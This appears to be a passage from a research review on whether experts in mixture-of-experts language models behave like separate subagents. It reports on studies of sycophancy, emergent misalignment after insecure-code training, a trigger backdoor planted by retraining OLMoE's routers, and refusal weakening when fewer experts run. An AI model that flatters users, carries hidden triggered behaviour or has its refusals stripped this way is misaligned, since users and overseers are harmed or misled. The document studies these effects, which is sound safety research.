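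Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on fragile tokens. The choice of experts clearly matters there, but these figures make the router look worse than it is. The gap is between the standard route and the best of 33, chosen with knowledge of the right token. Even if the routes differed only by luck, the best of 33 would be well ahead of a typical one. The alternatives are also all noisy versions of the standard route, so it sits in the middle of them and is unlikely to be the very best. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, it ranked in the top ten on 36.7 percent of fragile tokens, slightly above the 30.3 percent expected by chance.

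Some fragile tokens may also have several good continuations. If a solution contains "so" where "hence" would work equally well, a route that favours "so" isn't really better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their measure may overstate the room for improvement.

Still, training does little to improve the router's choices on these tokens, because it never tests how a different set of experts would have done on the same token.

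Yoon and colleagues tested whether a router could learn to choose better routes without knowing the answer. They retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001 percent of the model's parameters. On difficult tokens, they trained it to prefer the sampled set of experts with the lowest loss to its current choice. They then had Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b attempt each of 90 competition problems 160 times. The chance that at least one of $K$ attempts would succeed rose slightly for most values of $K$. When they reran the original solutions through the new router, its route was the best on 1.9 percent of fragile tokens, up from 0.6 percent. So a router can learn to choose some of the better routes it had missed, but this update recovered only a few of them.

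A search across all layers at once also gave modest gains. Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Routing by Analogy*, took questions with known answers and nudged the router's scores at each token in the direction that made the correct next token more likely. They left the model's weights unchanged and stored the improved scores together with the token's hidden state. For a new token, their method finds the most similar stored hidden state and blends the two sets of scores:

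$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{router}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{stored}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is near 1 when the match is close and near 0 when nothing similar is stored. Overall accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points in OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On medical licensing questions, OLMoE gained 6.3 points on the third of questions with the highest perplexity and lost 1.1 points on the third with the lowest. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that routing matters most where the model is unsure.

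Choosing different experts may not account for all of the gain, because the new scores also change the weights of experts that would have run anyway. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the question format, since the stored cases came from the same benchmarks as the test questions.

### Randomizing a trained router

In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) tested routers in an image model, where the tokens are small patches of a picture. They replaced one trained router at a time, without further training, with one that picked two experts at random for each patch. Accuracy held up in all but one of the intermediate layers, but it depended heavily on the routers in the last two expert layers. They then randomized several routers at once, starting from the first expert layer, and accuracy dropped quickly as they included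 more layers.

These results make sense if a badly chosen expert adds only a modest error to the residual stream. The rest of the network can tolerate one such error, but many add up. Few or no layers remain to correct an error made in the last layers, which would also help explain why Yoon and colleagues found the largest gap in the last layer.

A random choice does much less harm if the network has trained with it. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) shows this for attention, using gates that limit which earlier tokens a token can draw on. With all the attention weights frozen, perplexity was 10.7 with learned gates and 42.3 with random ones. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model where one layer could adapt to its gates, perplexity was 8.80 with either kind.

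### Training without a learned router

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained language models with many different routers from the start. Equifinality means reaching the same end state by different paths. Their main models had 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 one-neuron experts per layer. They trained these models on 1.64 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, about 14 passes through the collection.

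Most of their routers compress the hidden state to 64 numbers and select the experts whose learned vectors are closest to it in direction. They compared five variants of this cosine router. One selects 12 experts at once. Another selects four experts in each of three rounds, updating the hidden state between rounds. The others rescale the output, vary the number of rounds by layer, or compress the hidden state differently in each round. Over 15 runs, perplexity stayed between 33.93 and 34.72, and every pair of variants was equivalent to within about one point in a statistical test.

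They also tried routers that differ more, with one run each:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard learned router | 32.76 |
| Cosine router with as many parameters as the standard one | 33.14 |
| Five cosine variants | 33.93–34.72 |
| No experts, one ordinary block of 12 neurons | 34.49 |
| Random router, frozen throughout training | 35.03 |
| Fixed hash of the token's position | 36.04 |
| Cosine router with one active expert | 36.14 |

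The model with no experts, a plain 12-neuron block that does the same amount of feed-forward computation per token, beat the models with random and hash routers. With those two routers, having 1,024 experts to choose from brought no benefit. Even the best router improved on the plain block by only 1.7 points, which left little room for routers to differ. This helps explain why little is lost without a learned router, the result Ternovtsii and Bilak emphasise.

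They also report that zeroing all the experts in a trained model raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5, and conclude that the experts contribute substantially to the model's performance. This test has the same problem as removing DeepSeek's shared expert, because the rest of the network had learned to rely on the experts. The researchers do not extend their claim to models with billions of parameters.

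Dai and colleagues' comparison is larger, at 2 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. An ordinary model reached a loss of 2.060, a model that assigned tokens to experts by a fixed hash reached 1.932, and one with a learned router and one active expert reached 1.881. The hash therefore achieved about 70 percent of the learned router's improvement over the ordinary model. Because it hashes the token itself, each expert always receives the same vocabulary and can adapt to it. Ternovtsii and Bilak's hash uses the token's position in the text, so every expert receives every kind of word, which may be why their hash did so badly.

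A frozen random router also consistently sends similar hidden states to similar experts throughout training, unlike Riquelme and colleagues' router, which chose afresh for every patch. *Self-Routing* (2026) cites earlier work in which frozen or random routers remained competitive in some models of about GPT-2's size. Consistency may explain that result, and it may also help explain why Ahrac and colleagues' K-means router did nearly as well as a trained one.

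Learning the router may still make training faster and more reliable. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained tiny models with four experts on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. All five runs with a learned router solved the task, typically within about 10,000 passes through the data. With a frozen random router, four of five runs solved it, typically after about 27,500 passes. The fifth was still at chance accuracy after 40,000.

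*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) removes the central router, so whether each expert runs depends on that expert's own computation. In models of about 94 million parameters, this gave a perplexity of 28.7, compared with 29.6 for the ReMoE router, which runs every expert with a positive score. The router-free design comes closest to a group of independent agents because no other component selects the experts, but whether an expert runs is still a fixed function of one hidden state.

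### Small losses, large losses and matched controls

When removing an expert barely changes the loss, another expert may have produced a similar output, or later layers may have corrected the error. Engmann and colleagues measured how far the hidden state moves, which helps distinguish these cases. If it hardly moves, the remaining experts compensated for the loss of the removed one, or the removed one contributed little. If it moves far but the prediction stays the same, later layers corrected the change or were not sensitive to it.

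A large increase in loss after masking experts may mean only that the network is damaged. When Salomone and colleagues masked random sets of 16 of the 128 experts in Command A+, the loss on Arabic text rose by up to about 0.64, which nearly doubles perplexity. Masking the 16 experts most associated with Arabic raised the loss by 1.80. Without the random sets for comparison, a researcher could have attributed that whole increase to lost knowledge of Arabic.

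They also required selectivity, meaning that no other language or skill could suffer more than a third as much as the target. The Arabic set passed, since the worst side effect was a rise of 0.43 on English. For other sets, the result depended on the measure. Masking the code experts raised the loss on the text of coding problems by 1.29 but did not detectably change how many of 60 problems the model solved. Masking the mathematics experts cut accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on general reasoning, though these tests were small.

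The random sets need to match the Arabic set in how often their experts run on Arabic, as well as in size. Suppose an expert runs on 40 percent of Arabic tokens and 5 percent of English ones. Masking it will hurt Arabic more even if it does the same generic work in both languages. A fair control is another expert in the same layer that runs on about 40 percent of Arabic tokens. Salomone and colleagues chose the Arabic set for its heavy use on Arabic, so frequency alone could explain some of the effect of masking it.

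They also seem to have masked the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. Because the numbering is arbitrary, this set would mix experts that favour Arabic in some layers with unrelated experts in others, which would make real groups harder to find.

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) tests whether particular experts hold a particular fact. It compares masking those experts with masking random sets of the same size and, as a stricter control, with masking the experts identified for a different question. The same procedure selected both groups of identified experts, so they are likely to be similar in layer and frequency of use. If masking either group makes the model fail equally often, the experts help with that style of question in general and do not hold the individual fact.

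### Interchangeable experts and separate agents

These results count against the idea that a model's behaviour depends on which of several distinct characters the router picks at each token. For most tokens and most layers, a different set of experts would have produced nearly the same prediction.

Experts in separately trained models don't match closely either, though some roles loosely reappear. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared two runs that differed only in their random starting point. For a typical expert in one run, the closest match in the other shared about five of the 20 words it promoted most. They call this 500 times the chance level, but they calculated chance for a single random pair of lists. The best match among 1,024 random lists would share about one word, so the overlap is closer to five times chance.

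Models of equal quality can still behave differently. Ternovtsii and Bilak counted two models as equivalent if their average losses differed by less than 0.03. Suppose refusals made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, and one model gave each of those tokens a probability 20,000 times lower than the other did. Its loss on those tokens would be about 10 higher, but its average loss would be only about 0.01 higher. The two models would count as equivalent even though one refused harmful requests and the other almost never did.

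If experts can replace one another, their goals are less likely to differ, but they could still have goals. Two guards with the same orders can swap shifts without anyone noticing. An expert that can't be replaced doesn't necessarily have a goal either, just as a car needs its fuel pump even though the pump has no goals.

Yoon and colleagues' method could test more directly whether experts have different goals. The choice of experts matters most on fragile tokens, and the first word of a reply to a borderline request may well be one of them. A researcher could sample alternative routes at that word, for both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subject, and measure how each route changes the chance of a refusal.

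## Whether dispositions sit in particular experts

A disposition is a lasting tendency in behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, agreeing with the user or keeping up a persona. Dispositions are closer to motives than skills are, since two models with the same skills can use them very differently. If a model's tendency to refuse came from a few experts, and the rest of the model would comply without them, those experts would be good candidates for subagents.

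### Refusal

*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusal can depend more on a few experts than on others. These experts might aim to prevent harm, or they might only supply part of a signal that the rest of the model turns into a refusal.

A study of faster serving helps to tell these apart. Companies can make a model cheaper to run by using fewer experts per token. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects refusals. They kept about two thirds of the usual experts and dropped those with the lowest router scores, regardless of what those experts do. The table shows their results for 472 harmful requests embedded in text that discourages refusal.

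| Model | Rescales the selected weights | Harmful requests answered, all experts | Change with fewer experts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | no | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | no | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | yes | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | yes | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | yes | 86.9% | −5.3 |

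Three of the models became less likely to refuse but kept nearly all of their skill, with accuracy on MMLU falling by less than two points.

Those three models don't rescale the selected experts' weights, so dropping an expert also lowers their total weight. In the earlier four-expert example, dropping the second expert would cut the total from 0.87 to 0.64, and the layer would add less to the residual stream. A model that rescales the weights would give the remaining expert a weight of 1.

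Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Lowering the total weight alone made all three models answer more harmful requests. Removing the experts but restoring the total weight had this effect only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, then, refusal weakened mainly because the experts' combined output shrank, which can happen even if none of the removed experts specialized in refusal.

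Most of the change came from the prompt and the first few words of the reply. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 replies that turned harmful differed from the original reply at the first token. Running all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, and fewer after that, left the share of harmful requests the three models answered almost unchanged (−0.6 to +1.3 points). In DeepSeekMoE, however, the first token did not account for the increase.

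Earlier work had found that a single direction in the hidden state largely controls whether a model refuses. Dropping experts shifted the hidden state at the end of the prompt along this direction, towards values typical of harmless requests. Shifting the state back removed 97 percent of the first-token effect in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71 percent in OLMoE. The experts seem to contribute to a shared signal, and the model refuses when that signal is strong enough.

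*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compares how Mixtral routes the two kinds of prompt. Of the model's 256 experts, 216 received similar shares of the tokens in both. By a second measure, how sensitive the prediction loss is to each expert's row in the router, 245 were similar. The study used only ten prompts of each kind, so some of the remaining differences probably come from the prompts' wording.

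Siddiky also suppressed two sets of five experts. Out of 100 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 24 to 14 with one set and from 34 to 22 with the other. The unmodified model's refusals differed by 10 between the two runs, which is about as large as the effect of suppressing the experts.

Comparing each prompt's results with and without suppression is more informative. With the first set suppressed, 18 prompts lost their refusal and 8 gained one. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. With the second set suppressed, 15 prompts lost their refusal and 3 gained one, which is hard to attribute to chance, but 19 of the 34 original refusals survived. Siddiky concludes that the mechanism is distributed. The experiment didn't suppress other experts for comparison, so it can't show that these ten affect refusal more than others would.

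### Agreeing with the user

A model is sycophantic if it changes its answer to match what the user believes. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, measured this with pairs of multiple-choice questions that were the same except that one included the user's opinion. Let $s$ be the model's score for the option the user favours minus its score for the other option. The effect of the opinion is

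$$\Delta = s(\text{with opinion}) - s(\text{without opinion})$$

Suppose a model scores the right answer 2.0 and the wrong one 1.0. A user then says they believe the wrong answer, and the scores become 1.5 and 2.5. The value of $s$ rises from −1 to +1, so $\Delta$ is 2.

To find the source of this shift, they swapped the outputs of individual components between the two versions of a question. A component helps cause the shift if replacing its output with the one from the neutral version makes the shift smaller. The reverse swap tests whether the component can produce the shift in a neutral question. Swapping avoids some of the general damage that masking causes, because every output comes from a normal run of the model.

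In OLMoE, the search found five experts and eight attention heads (the parallel units in an attention step). In IBM's Granite, it found six experts and thirteen heads, and in Qwen1.5-MoE, ten heads and no experts. The Qwen1.5-MoE result gives little information about that model's shared expert, which runs for every token and so could not show up in a comparison of routed experts.

Changing which experts ran was a poor way to reduce sycophancy. Steering the router away from the experts associated with the user's belief removed 39 percent of the shift in OLMoE, 41 percent in Granite and 23 percent in Qwen1.5-MoE. It also cut scores on grade-school mathematics to between 68 and 85 percent of their original level. A better method left routing alone and edited the components' outputs:

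$$o \leftarrow o - c\,\langle o,\hat d\,\rangle\,\hat d$$

Here $o$ is a component's output, $\hat d$ is the direction in which a stated belief typically moves it, and $c$ sets the strength of the edit. At $c=1$, the edit removes exactly the part of the output along $\hat d$, so the output changes little when that part is small. The edit removed 60 to 87 percent of the shift and kept mathematics scores at 92 percent or more of their original level, but MMLU scores fell by 14 to 20 percent.

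Hassani and colleagues conclude that sycophancy depends more on what the components compute than on which experts run. They also cite earlier work in which routing followed topic more than behaviour.

Sycophancy looks more like pursuing an aim than promoting a fixed word does, because agreeing means choosing A with one user and B with another, but copying the user's opinion would explain this equally well. The researchers found attention heads that read the user's opinion and carry its effect forward. An expert that always raised the score of whichever option those heads had marked would seem to adapt to each user. A better test would be to have the user ask the model to argue against them, because an expert that only copies opinions would still favor the user's opinion, which would not please the user.

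### Preferences that a user states

Refusal and sycophancy come from a model's original training, so nobody knows in advance which weights to examine. In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) instead trained three models to follow users' preferences and looked for what had changed. Each training example had a system message (instructions the model receives before the conversation begins) that described what a group of users wanted, such as a formal style or explanations for expert readers.

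The researchers trained OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral in two stages. They first updated only the routers. Then they froze the routers and updated only the few experts in each layer that the retrained routers selected most often.

To find the features this training had added, they used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature $j$ has a vector for rebuilding the tuned model's activations and another for rebuilding the untuned model's. The lengths of the two vectors give a score:

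$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{untuned}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{untuned}}\rVert\right)} + 1\right)$$

A feature that matters equally in both models scores 0.5. One with a length of 1.0 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the other scores 0.95, so it belongs almost entirely to the tuned model. Only 111 of 65,536 features in OLMoE, 157 of 65,536 in Qwen3 and 132 of 131,072 in Mixtral scored at least 0.9.

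Many of these features were associated with particular experts. In Qwen3, one feature tracked how much the intended audience already knew. A single expert processed 52 percent of the tokens on which this feature was active, about eight times an even share. Different features were mostly associated with different experts.

The researchers then raised the router scores of these experts in the untuned model. Its predictions ended up closer to the tuned model's than when they boosted the same number of random experts, and they conclude that the boost moves the untuned model towards the tuned one. This comparison is probably biased in favor of the chosen experts, because the researchers had ranked them by how often the router selected them for these features. Boosting an expert that would often run anyway disturbs a model less than boosting one that wouldn't, which may partly explain why the predictions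 were closer.

The training method also makes a concentrated result more likely, because the second stage could change only a few experts in each layer. Islam and colleagues examined features at only one layer per model, and their evidence linking features to experts is correlational.

The question of motives depends more on what the features respond to. In OLMoE, 85 percent of them were active mainly on the system message, as were 82 percent in Qwen3. These features mostly represent the request itself, such as "this reader is a beginner". The training aimed for a lasting disposition to follow whatever preferences the message contains, and these features supply information that such a disposition would use. Mixtral is a partial exception, since 41 percent of its features were active mainly in the response. Those may help maintain a style while the model writes, though maintaining a style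 doesn't require an aim.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Training a model on one bad habit can change its behaviour in unrelated areas, which is usually called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts the best-known example, in which a model trained to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a weakened tendency to refuse, because the model misbehaves even when nobody asks for anything harmful.

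Separate experts might limit how far the effects of harmful training data spread. If training on insecure code changed only the experts that handle code, a model could write bad programs and still behave well in conversation. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* trained gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice, and found less emergent misalignment in the sparser models, which run a smaller share of their experts for each token.

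Three models are very few for a correlation, since they would fall in exactly the predicted order by chance one time in six. The models also come from different companies and differ in size, training data and many other respects.

An informal replication tested Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia that combines experts with an alternative to attention in some layers. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, at most 0.6 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 20 percent for GPT-4o in the original work. The testers speculate that the training mainly changed the experts for code, but they ran each condition only once. Some models without experts also barely react to such training, so the low rate doesn't show that the experts prevented the misalignment.

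Results from larger models count against that explanation. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and copies of them on secure code. Only two models were consistently more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code, and both were mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B. gpt-oss-20b was slightly less misaligned after insecure code. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, but that advice resembles the test questions about harm much more closely than insecure code does.

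Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. Their data can't fully separate the two, because every open model they tested with more than 200 billion parameters was a mixture-of-experts model. But the data show that having experts is not enough to contain the damage. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each select eight of 128 experts per layer, and only the larger one was consistently affected.

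The effects unsurprisingly spread beyond particular experts, because Schreiber and Goldstein also trained the attention weights, which every token uses. Most experts also handle several kinds of text, so changes made for code can affect conversation.

The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Much of the models' apparent quick recovery after a little good training disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. *Conditional misalignment* reports that some models behave well on standard questions but badly when the context contains certain cues. A sparse model's low misalignment score on standard questions therefore doesn't rule out misalignment in other contexts.

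In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models that became broadly misaligned had learned, on average, 93 percent of the insecure-coding task before the misalignment appeared. This helps to separate disposition from skill, because learning to write insecure code evidently doesn't make a model misaligned by itself.

None of this shows that the misalignment sits in particular experts. A direct test would take a misaligned model, restore the original weights of a few experts, and check whether its answers on unrelated subjects recover. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* also trained specific experts on bad data, but that tests whether changing those experts can cause misalignment, not where it sits in a model that is already misaligned.

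### A trigger that acts through one expert

In the most localized case, *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* froze OLMoE's experts and trained only the routers, so that inputs with a certain trigger produced a target behaviour. The model showed that behaviour about 99.8 percent of the time when the trigger was present, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs held up.

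The researchers then masked the expert in each layer that was most associated with the trigger. Across eight random seeds, the rate fell to about 23 percent, while masking comparable experts changed it little. Most of the effect came from a single expert in layer 2.

The term "pseudo-alignment" comes from research on mesa-optimization. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one its developers intended. It is pseudo-aligned if it behaves well in training but pursues that different objective on other inputs. The altered OLMoE's outward behavior is similar, since it is normal until the trigger appears.

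The researchers call their model an analogue because no part of it needs to search. An expert's "local objective" is their term for how training has fitted the expert to the tokens it receives, which is much simpler than a goal. Changing the routers can reveal the effects of that fit on triggered inputs. The behaviour depends on how the router divides up the hidden states, and a fixed function is enough to produce it.

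In a model that had not received the router training, the route from the trigger to the expert already existed, but it did not drive the output. The training changed when the experts ran and how much their outputs counted. It did not change this expert's weights, so the expert would return the same vector for the same hidden state before and after. The result shows that the model responds to a trigger, but it doesn't establish that the expert had a hidden motive all along. A test for a goal would have to change the situation so that the same goal required a different response.

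### Applying the five tests

The easiest test for a part to pass is whether it affects which behaviour the model produces. The trigger-linked expert clearly passes, and so do the sycophancy experts in OLMoE and Granite. Experts also affect refusal, but in two of the three models whose refusal weakened, the total weight of the experts' output was enough to explain the change.

No expert has shown an aim distinct from the whole model's. The trigger-linked expert comes closest, because the behaviour it supports conflicts with how the model otherwise acts, but researchers created that conflict by retraining the routers. Sycophancy conflicts with giving correct answers, but both attention heads and experts carry it, so it looks like a tendency of the whole network.

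An expert that used varied means to reach an aim would be much better evidence. Sycophancy requires different answers for different users, but copying the user's views explains that. For refusal, the earlier pair of requests about poisoning would make a good test. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did test safe requests, and Qwen1.5-MoE refused 18.8 percent of them with fewer experts, down from 24.0 percent. That drop fits a general push towards refusing at least as well as an aim of preventing harm.

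The findings on persistence suggest that experts don't have to maintain an aim. Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite refused about as often as usual when all their experts ran only for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply. By then the model has usually begun to refuse, and the words already written make it likely to continue.

The last test is whether removing experts removes an aim and not only a skill. Three models refused less when they ran with fewer experts, but their accuracy held, so they had not just lost skill. However, this effect did not require any specific expert to be absent. In Mixtral, suppressing the five experts in the second set left more than half of the refusals in place, so those refusals did not depend on these experts.

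## What it would take for experts to have different goals

Researchers have not found an expert with a goal different from the whole model's. One reason to expect this is that training adjusts all the experts to reduce the same loss.

### One loss for every expert

Write $\theta_i$ for the weights of expert $i$ and $T_t$ for the set of experts that the router selects for token $t$. The layer's output for that token is

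$$y_t = \sum_{j\in T_t} g_j(x_t)\,E_j(x_t;\theta_j)$$

Expert $i$'s weights can affect the loss $L$ only through these outputs, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i} = \sum_{t\,:\,i\in T_t} g_i(x_t)\,J_i(x_t)^{\top}\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}$$

$J_i$ is the expert's Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change in each of its weights would change each entry of its output. The vector $\delta_t$ is how much the loss would change if the layer's output changed. It is the same for every expert selected for the token.

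Suppose $\delta_t$ is (0.4, −0.2) for the token in the earlier example, where the experts' weights were 0.73 and 0.27. Training pushes both experts to lower the first entry of their output and raise the second, and it pushes expert 1 harder because its weight is larger.

Experts therefore differ in which tokens they are trained on, how heavily the router weighted their outputs on those tokens, and how their parameters turn a hidden state into an output, but they are all trained to reduce the same loss. In game theory terms, they are like players who all receive the same payoff, so none can gain at another's expense.

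Attention carries information forward, so $\delta_t$ includes the effect of the layer's output on the shared loss for later tokens as well as the next one. Experts usually share a training signal in reinforcement learning too, where a model practises a task and receives a reward for the result. One reward for the finished answer replaces the prediction loss, and every expert that ran learns from it.

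A single loss can produce a clear division of labour, so specialization is not evidence that experts have separate objectives. In *Guided by the Experts*, Liao and Kyrillidis (2025) trained a simplified mixture of 25 experts to imitate one with five, using the same squared error for all 25. Each of the five original experts ended up with exactly one close match, and the other 20 experts went unused.

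### When one loss teaches opposite habits

A second mathematical study shows a gap in this argument. In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) analysed data that falls into clusters, where the correct answer combines a function specific to each cluster with a function common to all of them. The common function is multiplied by a coefficient that is positive in some clusters and negative in others, and the coefficients sum to zero. They prove that an ordinary network fails to detect this structure, while a mixture of experts can assign different experts to different clusters and learn both functions.

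Suppose there are two clusters, with coefficients of +1 and −1. One expert learns to add the common function and the other learns to subtract it. Given the same input, they would change the answer in opposite directions, even though both were trained on the same loss.

So a part that learned from a narrow range of cases may act elsewhere as if it had a different goal. In a simple grid world, for example, a corridor has eight squares, numbered from west to east, with food in square 1 and water in square 8. Reaching either one earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The router uses expert A in squares 2 to 4 and expert B in squares 5 to 7. Expert A learns to move west, and expert B learns to move east.

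Suppose we now force A to run in square 7, one step from the water. If its rule is "go west" or "go to the food", it will walk six steps to the food, as if water had no value to it. If its rule is "go to the nearest reward", it will step east to the water. All three rules earned the same reward in the squares where A learned, so training didn't favor any of them.

Swapping the food and the water distinguishes the first two rules. An expert following the rule "go west" will now walk to the water, which shows that food was never its goal.

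The reply shows that a shared loss does not guarantee shared behaviour. It does less to show that experts have goals, because an expert can behave oddly outside its slice just by applying a learned pattern where it no longer fits. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with removing part of a network. Another part may take over in situations it never handled in training, where there is no reason to expect it to perform well. It is at least as likely to perform poorly as to pursue a different goal competently.

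The reply also requires each expert to learn from a narrow slice of the data, but most experts in current language models receive a mixture of unrelated text. The router normally sends an expert the kinds of tokens it learned from, so unusual behaviour would appear mainly when routing changes. Researchers created such a case in OLMoE by retraining its routers, but a fixed response to a trigger was enough to explain the result.

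### Four conditions

Distinct goals would be more likely under four conditions:

- **Separate losses or rewards.** Each expert would have its own $\delta_t$, so a change that helped one could hurt another.
- **Routing that lasts for a whole task.** One expert could carry an aim through to the end, instead of giving way to others at the next token.
- **Memory.** An expert could keep track of what it had already done.
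- **Freedom from load-balancing quotas.** An expert that succeeded could gain more control over the model's behaviour.

Researchers have built systems that meet each of these conditions, although they were mostly trying to divide up skills or remove unwanted behaviour.

### Separate skills

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, tested whether experts would come to handle separate tasks without being assigned them. They drew 50 kinds of fact from a public database, each with five sentence templates and 200 pairs of names to fill them. They then trained one-layer models that select one expert per token.

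Training on prediction alone gave diffuse routing, with no clear match between tasks and experts. Adding a load-balancing penalty did not change this. A third version added a loss for the router:

$$L_{\text{router}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\log p_{x,e_x}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $e_x$ is the expert that the researchers assigned to token $x$'s task, and $p_{x,e_x}$ is the probability the router gives that expert. A token adds about 0.11 to the sum if this probability is 0.9, and about 2.30 if it is 0.1. With this loss, the router sent each task mainly to one expert. Accuracy was similar in all three versions.

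Nandakumar and colleagues also prove that there is a one-layer model in which every task has its own expert. For a task with five templates of up to ten tokens and 200 facts, the expert needs only about 250 neurons. In the experiments, however, ordinary training didn't find such a model.

The extra loss guides where the router sends each token, but the experts still all learn from the same prediction loss. The paper's routing example had 20 tasks and only seven experts, so most experts had to serve several tasks. The extra loss is a way to make experts specialize, but the argument from the shared loss still applies.

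*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) separates the experts much further. It makes several copies of a language model and trains each independently on a different collection of text. It then merges the copies into one mixture-of-experts model and continues training it.

Before the merge, each copy is a complete language model. It has its own attention, so it can use what it wrote earlier and carry out a whole task alone. If one copy learned from sales scripts and another from product safety reports, the two could plausibly develop different dispositions as well as different knowledge. Both would have learned by predicting text, so the difference would again come from the data. After the merge, the parts again share one loss, and a router chooses between them for each token.

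A router can also choose an expert for more than one token at a time. Nandakumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fan, Messmer and Jaggi in which routing token by token often led experts to specialize in shallow features of grammar, while choosing one expert for a whole sequence encouraged them to specialize by subject.

*Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi, 2026) describes a system that chooses experts for a whole prompt and divides the training data among them through competition instead of a quota. The seven experts are adapters, small sets of weights added to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The system gives every prompt and every expert a position in a space of safety-related traits, such as privacy or attempted jailbreaks. An expert's share of a prompt depends on how close it is to that prompt compared with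 the other experts. Each expert's position moves to increase its total share, which reduces the share left for the others.

For about 90 percent of prompts, the expert with the largest share also predicted the text best. When the researchers shuffled the shares between prompts, the figure fell to about 15 percent. They also traced harmful behaviour to a single expert. Retraining only that expert cut the success rate of attacks on a standard test from 51 to 2 percent.

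This competition changes only the experts' positions, so it is less like a contest between agents than it looks. The adapters' weights are trained to predict text, and each prompt counts in proportion to the expert's share. Nothing trains an adapter to write in a way that would bring it more prompts.

### Separate values

In *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) present TrinityX, a system with one expert each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They trained the first on 20,000 instructions with responses, the second on 27,186 safe answers to questions, and the third on an expanded set of questions that test truthfulness. A router then combines the outputs of all three.

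The table shows their results with LLaMA-2-7B, grouped by the value the fine-tuning targeted. The second column gives the share of comparisons the model's answers won.

| Value targeted | Helpfulness win rate | Unsafe replies | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.8% | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| Helpfulness | 89.0% | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| Harmlessness | 81.5% | 23.1% | 80.2% |
| Honesty | 85.5% | 2.1% | 63.0% |

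In this model, honesty training produced the fewest unsafe replies and harmlessness training produced the highest truthfulness score, the reverse of what you would expect from their names. The names evidently describe the training data better than the resulting behaviour.

The reported set-up is also inconsistent. The method feeds the experts hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but the listed settings give them word-frequency vectors of 500, so it is hard to know what the results measure.

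Even a perfectly separated harmlessness expert might have no goal. Training on safe answers rewards an expert for making such answers more likely, which it could do without responding to whether anyone would be harmed. The earlier pair of requests about poisoning would test whether it does respond to that. The expert also can't veto an answer, because the system only multiplies its output by a weight and adds it to the others'.

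### Different behaviour from one reward

Cloud and colleagues come closer to separating goals. They trained a small agent in a five-by-five grid with a diamond in one square and a ghost in another. The agent had two experts and a gate that set how much each contributed. Reaching either the diamond or the ghost earned a reward of 1, although the researchers wanted the agent to go only to diamonds.

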